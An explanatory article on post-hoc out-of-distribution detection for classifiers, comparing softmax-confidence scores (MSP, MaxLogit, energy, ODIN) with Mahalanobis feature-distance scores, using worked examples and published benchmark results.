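# Out-of-distribution detection from one confidence or distance score, and from the full softmax profile

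## What an out-of-distribution detector has to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that come from a different source than a classifier's training data, and that the classifier therefore can't be trusted to label. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns every image to one of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives users' selfies. Without some check, the classifier would label every selfie as a dish.

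Inputs from the source that supplied the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector classifies each input separately as ID or OOD. The classifier's label stands if the input is ID, but a person or another system should handle the input if it is OOD. A post-hoc detector works with a trained classifier without retraining it, using values the network already computes to produce a label.

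### From an image to a predicted class

Take a classifier with C classes and an input image x. All the layers except the last turn x into a feature vector h, a list of D numbers. (D is 768 for ViT-B, a common vision transformer.) The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and computes one logit per class:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

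p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The list p = (p_1, …, p_C) is the softmax vector, and the predicted class is the one with the largest entry. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0, so the softmax vector is (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) and the predicted class is cat.

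The three probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Given a photo of an airplane, the classifier still has to split the probability among cat, dog and truck. The split may be uneven, because the exponential magnifies small gaps between logits, so a gap of 2 makes one probability more than 7 times the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit got a probability of 91% on average. A high probability by itself is therefore poor evidence that the image belongs to any of the classes.

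### A score and a threshold

A detector boils the network's numbers down to a single score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives the usual rule: accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise. Higher means more ID-like. (Some papers flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.)

Setting λ requires only ID data. The detector scores held-out ID inputs that were not used in training, and λ is set so that the desired share of them score at least λ. For example, to accept 95% of ID inputs using 1,000 held-out images, λ is set so that 50 of the images score below it. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) uses the general form, in which λ is the α-quantile of the held-out scores for an acceptance rate of 1 − α.

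This procedure controls only false alarms. The share of OOD inputs that get past λ depends on what those inputs look like. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that trading off missed OOD inputs against false alarms requires some OOD examples to measure the misses.

Setting the threshold on training data instead of a held-out set can flag far more ID inputs than intended. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) compared the two in 96 settings covering image, text and document data. With a target of flagging 10% of ID inputs, thresholds from training data flagged 19.4%, and thresholds from held-out test data flagged 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to the features, whose spread along individual dimensions differs between training and test inputs, so the scores of training inputs don't reliably predict the scores of new ones. The rate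 with training-data thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the target across model families. These are one researcher's measurements, but it is unsurprising that the rate exceeds the target when networks have fitted their training data closely.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Imagine a detector that gives the following scores to five ID images and five OOD images.

| Score | True source | Decision at λ = 0.62 | OOD images with a lower score |
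| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | ID | accept | 5 |
| 0.96 | OOD | accept (error) | |
| 0.95 | ID | accept | 4 |
| 0.91 | ID | accept | 4 |
| 0.84 | ID | accept | 4 |
| 0.71 | OOD | accept (error) | |
| 0.66 | OOD | accept (error) | |
| 0.62 | ID | accept | 2 |
| 0.48 | OOD | flag | |
| 0.35 | OOD | flag | |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts at least 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector has to accept all five, which means lowering λ to 0.62. Three of the five OOD images score at least 0.62, so FPR95 is 60%.

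AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, and the last column counts the ones that come out in the right order: 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 19, so AUROC is 76%. A coin flip gets 50% and a perfect detector 100%. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as λ moves. The area under that curve equals the pair probability.)

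FPR95 and AUROC can react very differently to the same change. If the lowest ID score rises from 0.62 to 0.80 and the other scores stay the same, FPR95 drops from 60% to 20%, while AUROC rises only from 76% to 84%. FPR95 depends on the low tail of the ID scores, so a few unusual ID images can determine it. AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images, including many whose scores are far from any threshold that would be used in practice.

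Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than FPR95 or AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing the common kind. Rarity doesn't change FPR95 or AUROC, but it does affect how to interpret them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID images with an FPR95 of 60%. It will flag 40 OOD images and 495 ID ones. If 1,000 of the images were OOD instead, both measures would stay the same, but the detector would flag 400 OOD images and 450 ID ones.

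Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so their figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as above, with ID inputs as the "positive" class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD inputs as positive. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, which is also how *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) computes it. In the table above, catching all five OOD images means flagging every image that scores up to 0.96, including four of the five ID images, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 80% under this definition. AUROC is the same under both.

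### Unknown classes, changed conditions and plain mistakes

A classifier might be wrong about an input in three different situations, and a detector that is good at detecting one may be bad at detecting another. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical classifier that separates apes from bears.

- Someone shows it a meerkat. The true class is not on the list, so no label can be right. This is an unknown class, or semantic shift.
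- Someone shows it a blurred ape, or an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data. The right label exists, but conditions have changed. This is covariate shift.
- Someone shows it an ordinary bear, much like the training bears, and it outputs "ape". Nothing about the input is out of the ordinary. Catching such cases goes by the name of misclassification detection, or failure prediction.

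OOD detection mostly means detecting classes the classifier wasn't trained on, like the meerkat. *COOkeD* (2025) describes the standard view that a familiar class under changed conditions still counts as ID, because the classifier ought to be able to handle it. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions. In medical imaging, for example, the designers may want predictions only for images just like the training ones, in which case the detector should reject a changed image.

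Detectors respond to changed conditions, however OOD is defined. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled photos of the known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet test. For most detectors, AUROC on the harder OOD datasets fell by more than 10%. The smallest drop was from 72.85% to 66.17%. In a deployment where lighting and cameras vary, many of the images a detector flags may therefore show known classes.

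The ordinary bear causes a subtler problem. If the image is hard and the classifier splits its probability between the two labels, the top probability is low and the detector flags the image. This helps a user who wants reliable labels, but a standard OOD test counts it as an error because the bear is ID. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual protocol rewards a score for accepting wrong predictions on ID inputs.

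The two aims can also favor different models. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix model was better at telling the photos from handwritten digits but worse at assigning low confidence to its own errors on ordinary photos. They propose two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is ID and one for whether the label is right. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that methods that had done well at OOD detection did not necessarily catch more errors on in-domain images.

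### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD inputs come from unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, and far-OOD inputs come from unknown classes that resemble them little. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the ID data only in its classes, and far-OOD if it also looks obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photos of airplanes, birds, trucks and so on), Zhang and colleagues count the other everyday objects in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far.

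Grouping datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content works for ten classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it is hard to say what counts as close, so Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD data is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined. On CIFAR-100, where the datasets are grouped by content, near-OOD data is sometimes easier. For example, the detector that thresholds the largest softmax probability reaches an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD data and 77.76% on far-OOD data.

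Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure the distance instead. They embed the ID and OOD images with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and cluster the datasets into near, mid and far. House numbers are mid for CIFAR classifiers but far for a Tiny ImageNet classifier, so how near an OOD dataset is depends on the ID dataset it is compared with.

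### What the score reads

Every detector of this kind ends in one number. The detectors differ in what they read before they get there, and the information that they throw away at that stage is gone by the time λ comes in. There are four main sources for the number:

- The top score. The detector keeps the largest softmax probability (or the largest logit) and ignores the rest.
- The nearest-class distance. The detector goes back to the feature vector h and measures how far it lies from the closest class mean, usually in units of the data's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance).
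- The shape of the whole softmax vector. The detector reads all C probabilities but not which class each belongs to. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is the standard example.
- The softmax vector with class identities kept. The detector compares the probabilities, class by class, with what is normal for the predicted class, for instance with an average softmax vector (a class template).

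Suppose the cat, dog and truck classifier outputs the softmax vectors (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) for three inputs. All three have the same top score. Entropy separates the second vector from the other two, but it can't separate the first from the third because they contain the same numbers in a different order. A detector can tell those two apart only if it uses which class each probability belongs to. If the classifier usually assigns most of the remaining probability to dog when the input is a real cat, the third vector is unusual for a cat.

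Using more information doesn't guarantee better detection, and all four methods share a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, while scores based on logits or softmax measure whether the model is unsure which known label to pick. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. In one demonstration, a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, presumably because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance then separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The logits and the softmax vector are functions of h, so if two images have the same features, no score computed from the softmax vector can separate them either. This argument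 implies a minimum error for every method in the list, but it doesn't show which method comes closest to that minimum.

### Neural collapse

Several detectors depend on a regularity in how trained networks arrange their features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the training error had reached roughly zero, using three types of network on seven datasets, and observed four changes happening together in the last layer. The feature vectors of each class converged toward their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long, equally spaced and as far apart as this symmetry allows (for C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1)). Each class's weight vector w_c lined up with its class mean. Finally, the classifier came to choose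 the class whose mean was nearest to the feature vector.

Under collapse, an ID input should sit close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, which gives a detector a pattern to check inputs against. Real networks only approximate this pattern. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite evidence that collapse often appears on the training data but not on the test data. Sometimes the feature space has too few dimensions for full collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that C equally spaced means need at least C − 1 feature dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore need 999, but a ViT-B has only 768.

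## Scoring an input by softmax confidence

The simplest OOD score is the largest entry of the softmax vector, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = max_c p_c

The classifier already computes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when it labels an input, so the detector needs almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 as a baseline for later methods. They ran trained classifiers on test inputs and on inputs from other sources, and measured how well MSP separated the two. The table shows some of their results.

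| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of OOD inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | Photos of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| Movie reviews (positive or negative) | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
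| News text (parts of speech) | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| News text (parts of speech) | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech (speech sounds) | The same speech with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech (speech sounds) | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

MSP beat chance everywhere, but the margin varied widely. It did worst on weblogs, which are close in style to the news text. The speech recognizer outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most time steps, so Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped the blank's logit before computing the softmax.

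They also tested a second speech network, which labeled single frames of audio. Distortion raised its error rate only slightly, from 29.69% on the normal test set to 30.43%. This left MSP with little signal, and its AUROC averaged 80% over eight kinds of noise and Chinese speech, with a low of 68% for restaurant noise. MSP drops when the classifier spreads its probability over several labels, which it may not do on an unfamiliar input.

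As with random noise, the probabilities in the last column are misleading as absolute confidences, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading them that way. The digit classifier gave printed letters an average of 92%, so a rule like "trust anything above 90%" would be useless there. Even on CIFAR-10's own test photos, the classifier's wrong labels had an average probability of 80%. MSP still works as a detector because only the relative scores matter, and real digits usually score higher than 92%.

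### How MSP depends on the other logits

MSP keeps one entry of the softmax vector, but that entry depends on every logit. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(z_max), where z_max is the largest logit, gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_max))

with the sum running over the C − 1 other classes. A class that ties with the top one adds 1 to the sum, and a class whose logit is 7 lower adds about 0.0009. With ten classes, a top logit that leads all the others by 7 gives an MSP of 0.99. With 1,000 classes, the same lead gives only 0.52, because 999 tiny terms add up to 0.91.

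Taking logarithms of the original formula splits MSP into two parts:

log MSP = z_max − log Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum now includes all C classes. Each part is an OOD score in its own right. The first is the maximum logit, known as MaxLogit. The second, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the energy score that Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. (They define the energy as the negative of this quantity, so ID inputs have low energy, and then flip the sign to get a score.) The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It is never below z_max and never exceeds it by more than log C.

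Log MSP equals MaxLogit minus the energy score. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that the three scores differ in how they use the logits below the top one. If the logit of a competing class goes up, MSP falls, MaxLogit stays the same and the energy score rises.

### Two kinds of information that softmax loses

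Consider four inputs to a classifier with ten classes:

| Input | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two strong classes | 10, 10, then eight 0s | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |
| One weak class | 2, then nine 0s | 0.45 | 2 | 2.80 |
| One strong class | 10, then nine 0s | 0.9996 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Two strong classes, all logits lowered by 8 | 2, 2, then eight −8s | 0.50 | 2 | 2.69 |

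The input with two strong classes might be a photo of a husky, given to a classifier with separate classes for huskies and malamutes. The input with one weak class has low logits for every class. Their MSP scores are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.45, although their maximum logits are 10 and 2.

Part of the trouble is that adding the same constant k to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. It multiplies every exponential by exp(k), which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. Lowering all ten logits by 8 therefore leaves MSP at 0.50, while MaxLogit and the energy score both drop by 8. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photo an MSP of 1.0 and a photo of a house number an MSP of 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

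*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers a plausible explanation for why the overall level of the logits might indicate whether an input is ID. A network's filters respond strongly to the patterns that distinguish its classes. An image without those patterns tends to produce a shorter feature vector h, and since each logit is w_c · h + b_c, a shorter h generally means smaller logits.

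This is only a tendency. Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but that claim seems too strong to rely on. The usual training loss is computed from the softmax vector, so one could add a different constant to all the logits of each image and get the same labels and training loss but very different energy scores. The case for the energy score therefore has to rest on how well it performs.

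The other loss is that classes share a fixed amount of probability, so similar classes split it. Raising a second logit from 0 to 10 cuts MSP from 0.9996 to 0.50, even though the evidence for the first class hasn't changed. A low MSP can therefore mean that the image fits no class well, which is a reason to suspect an OOD input, or that it fits two classes very well, which mostly isn't.

### MaxLogit and energy in tests

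Splitting should matter more when a classifier has many similar classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this by comparing MSP with MaxLogit on small and large problems. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the average AUROC was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. On Places365, which has photos of 365 kinds of scene, it was 76.0% for MSP and 85.8% for MaxLogit.

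MaxLogit's average gain on Places365 overstates how much it helps on realistic inputs. Three of the five OOD sets were synthetic, and one of them, computer-generated blobs, accounts for about half of the gain (AUROC rose from 72% to 98%). On photos of scene types missing from Places365, the hard and realistic case, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. The gain on ImageNet was also small, from 85.2% to 87.2%, although ImageNet has almost three times as many classes. Softmax does split probability among similar classes, but the number of classes doesn't predict how much MaxLogit will help.

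MaxLogit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several correct labels. Classifiers for such images usually don't use softmax, since a higher probability for "person" shouldn't lower the probability for "bicycle". Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.3% on MS-COCO, a dataset of this kind, and that applying a softmax to the logits and using the MSP instead lowered AUROC by 19.6%.

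Liu and colleagues tested the energy score with a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy, but average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On the house-number and texture datasets, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP but a worse AUROC. On average, energy accepted fewer OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, but was only slightly better at ranking in-distribution images above OOD images.

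*TriScore* (2026) notes that training can leave some classes with persistently higher logits than others, which shifts the energy score for reasons unrelated to the input. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the input

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that keeps MSP but makes two changes to what goes into it.

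The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. The label stays the same, but the probabilities become more even as T grows. For large T, the exponentials are nearly linear, and

MSP ≈ 1 / (C − G/T), where G = Σ (z_max − z_j)

G is the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. For the inputs in the example above, G is 90 with one strong class, 80 with two strong classes and 18 with one weak class. A high temperature therefore largely fixes the splitting problem, because a second strong class removes one of the nine gaps instead of halving the probability. It doesn't recover the constant, since lowering all the logits by 8 leaves every gap unchanged. LogitGap, a later score, builds on the same gaps.

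Liang and colleagues found a matching pattern in real logits. For a CIFAR-10 photo of a dog, the cat logit was close to the dog logit, while the vehicle logits were far below. For an OOD photo with one high logit, the other logits were close together. At temperature T = 1, the close cat logit lowers the dog photo's softmax score. Raising T removes this effect, though increases beyond about T = 100 made little difference.

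ODIN's second change is to the image. It shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log MSP)

It then scores x′ instead of x. The gradient tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, so the same small step raises their scores more. This requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet photos as OOD data, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they tested on, which a detector in real use wouldn't have. They report, however, that the choice of tuning data appears unimportant. ODIN also did little for near-OOD inputs. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

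### Overconfidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of classifier networks becomes more confident in the limit as inputs move away from the training data, although one might expect confidence to fall.

The proof concerns networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. It cuts the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits are

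z_c(αx) = α (v_c · x) + a_c

with fixed vectors v_c and constants a_c. The class with the largest v_c · x pulls ahead, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and MSP approaches 1.

The result needs three assumptions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. Convolutions, skip connections, leaky ReLU, and max or average pooling all qualify. Smooth activations and layer normalization don't, so the theorem doesn't cover a standard vision transformer.
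- No two classes may have the same vector v_c in the same region, since they would then tie forever. Trained networks almost certainly satisfy this.
- The inputs must be unbounded. Pixel values are not, since they run from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

In tests by Hein and colleagues, high confidence rarely depended on the last assumption. They scaled up random noise images until the classifier gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of the four classifiers tested still gave a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them.

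Temperature scaling can't fix this, because a lead that grows without limit still does so when divided by a fixed T, only more slowly. MaxLogit and energy usually have the same problem. If v_c · x is positive for at least one class, the maximum logit also grows without limit, and the input eventually outscores every ID image.

Training on noise can improve the detection of some OOD images. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give near-uniform probabilities on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. It did not improve detection of CIFAR-100 photos, the OOD images that most resemble the classifier's own classes, where the AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%.

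MSP can work even though confidence grows with distance, because "far" means something different in the theorem than in a typical OOD test. Pearce and colleagues use "far" for unfamiliar photos with ordinary pixel values. These photos produce the short feature vectors described above, which lower MSP much as a higher temperature would. How well MSP works also depends on how the classes are arranged. They trained a small network on three classes of digits, with its last-layer weights either frozen in various positions or free to move. Test accuracy stayed around 99.5% for every arrangement, but the AUROC on clothing images was high only when the weights were evenly spaced or free to move. (Neural collapse also produces even spacing.) When MSP failed on common benchmarks, the cause was more often OOD images whose features overlapped with those of ID images than runaway confidence.

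### How researchers regard MSP now

MSP is still the standard baseline in applied work. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant disease classification, measures every other method against it. MSP also remains hard to beat by a clear margin. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) tested a newer score on BERT and GPT-2 models that sort research abstracts into 176 classes. The new score had no clear advantage over MSP or MaxLogit, and energy did worse than all three.

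The old expectation that MaxLogit and energy improve on MSP has not held up across networks. Shijo and colleagues measured FPR95 for networks trained on ImageNet, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

Each score performs best in one case. High competing logits are a sign of OOD inputs in the ResNet but of ID inputs in the MobileNet. Averaged over all six networks, MaxLogit has the best FPR95 of the three scores and MSP has the best AUROC.

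Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, found larger differences. On a Swin-B network, AUROC was 81.84% for MSP, 62.45% for energy and 46.43% for ODIN, which is worse than chance. On a ConvNeXt-B, energy reached 87.33% and MSP only 74.25%. Results also differ between Swin networks of the same size. Shijo and colleagues used a Swin Transformer as large as a Swin-B, and energy reached an AUROC of 82.18% on it. The two studies' OOD datasets overlap heavily, so the difference probably comes from how the networks were trained. Anyone choosing among these scores has to test them on the actual network.

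Li and colleagues object that such scores measure doubt about the label, but they use MSP as a main example because it is "still highly competitive". Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes and get low confidence even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photos with OOD images, logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 60%. The reverse error, accepting OOD images as ID, was just as common. Across 14 ImageNet models, MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy had an average FPR95 of over 60%. A text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, yet these scores accepted more than 92% of the inputs from two other datasets.

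Misleading cues in the training data can make the problem worse. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a classifier whose training photos mostly show dogs on grass and wolves in snow. A cat on grass can then get a high softmax probability for "dog" and a dog in snow a low one, so a threshold on MSP would accept the cat and flag the dog.

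## Scoring an input by distance in feature space

A feature vector unlike anything in the training data can still get a high softmax confidence. Distance scores instead compare the vector with those of the training images. The best known is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

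### The Mahalanobis detector

Setting up the detector takes one pass over the labeled training images. For each class c, it averages the feature vectors of the N_c training images of that class:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ h_i

It then measures how the feature vectors scatter around their own class means, pooling all N training images into one covariance matrix:

V = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_{y_i}) (h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

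Here y_i is the label of image i. The diagonal of V holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. All classes share V. With 768 features, V has about 295,000 distinct entries, and few datasets have enough images per class to estimate a separate V for each class.

For a new image, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

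d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

V⁻¹ is easier to understand after rotating the axes to line up with the principal components, which are directions along which the features vary without correlation. The squared distance is then a plain sum, Σ l_j² / λ_j, where l_j is the displacement along direction j and λ_j is the variance in that direction. A displacement of 1 adds 1 to the sum if the variance is 1, but 25 if the variance is 0.04. (Taking the minimum discards the distances to all the other classes, which Kim and Yoon use in MahaVar.)

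Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photos of house numbers as OOD data:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 89.89% | 67.81% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| ODIN | 95.77% | 18.13% |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 99.20% | 2.63% |

The full method adds an ODIN-style nudge to the image and a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights with 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset under test. The weights can fail badly on other data. When Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, fitted them on house numbers instead and tested a CIFAR-100 ResNet on photos of scenes, AUROC fell from 98.2% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. Most later work, like the rest of this section, uses only the last layer, which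 needs no OOD data.

### Why Gaussian classes imply a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justify the distance by a link to the softmax classifier. Suppose the feature vectors of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and the shared covariance V. The density of class c at h is then exp(−d_c/2) times a constant, and the constant is the same for every class because V is. If a share β_c of all inputs belongs to class c, Bayes' rule gives

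p_c = β_c exp(−d_c/2) / Σ β_k exp(−d_k/2)

Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

d_c = hᵀV⁻¹h − 2 μ_cᵀV⁻¹h + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The term hᵀV⁻¹h doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. What remains in the exponent is linear in h:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c, with w_c = V⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

This is exactly a softmax classifier with a linear last layer.

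The implication doesn't hold in reverse. Multiplying every class density by the same function of h leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore say only that the features of a trained network "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax. But that test compares distances to different classes for the same h, so hᵀV⁻¹h cancels there too. The test can't show whether the Gaussian model gets the overall size of the distance right, which the detector depends on.

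The derivation also shows how the distance relates to the scores of the previous section. If the Gaussian model holds and all classes are equally common, then, up to a constant,

−½ min_c d_c = max_c z_c − ½ hᵀV⁻¹h

Half the Mahalanobis score is therefore MaxLogit minus the very term that softmax cancels.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0). Both have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second.

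| Feature vector | Top class probability | Squared distance to the nearest mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9997 | 25 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 4 |
| (−3, 0) | above 0.9999 | 9 |

For the point (0, 1), the squared distances are 0²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25 to the first mean and 4²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 41 to the second. The classifier uses only half their difference, which is 8, so it gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.9997. The point (2, 0) is halfway between the means, at a squared distance of 4 from each, so each class gets a probability of 0.5.

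A distance threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would accept (2, 0) and flag (0, 1), while a threshold on MSP would do the opposite. For a two-dimensional Gaussian class, that distance threshold would be near a squared distance of 6. About 14% of the class's members have a squared distance above 4, but only about 4 in a million have one above 25.

The softmax probabilities don't depend on the second coordinate. The gap between the logits is 8 − 4h₁, where h₁ is the first coordinate, so even the point (0, 100) gets a probability of 0.9997. The class means don't differ along the second axis, so displacement along it is no evidence for either class. The Mahalanobis distance responds only weakly to the first axis, because the midpoint between the means is just two standard deviations from each, and the minimum distance is the same whether or not another class is equally close.

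### Directions that classification hardly uses

In a real network, the equivalent of the second axis is a large set of directions with little variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether these directions matter for detection. They doubted the usual explanation of the Mahalanobis detector because softmax training tends to spread each class's features outward from the origin in a different direction, and classes spread this way can't share a covariance matrix.

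They used the same setup as Lee and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as OOD data. Its feature vectors have 512 dimensions. A simple classifier that received only the 9 principal components with the most variance reached an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, accuracy was 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. (Nine is also the largest number of dimensions that the differences between ten class means can span.)

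Kamoi and Kobayashi then computed the distance using subsets of the components. They also tried the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores classes. It fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and measures the distance to their overall mean.

| Distance | Components | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the nearest class mean | all 512 | 93.92% |
| To the nearest class mean | 1–9 | 88.09% |
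| To the nearest class mean | 10–512 | 94.05% |
| To the overall mean (marginal) | all 512 | 93.92% |
| To the overall mean (marginal) | 10–512 | 93.94% |

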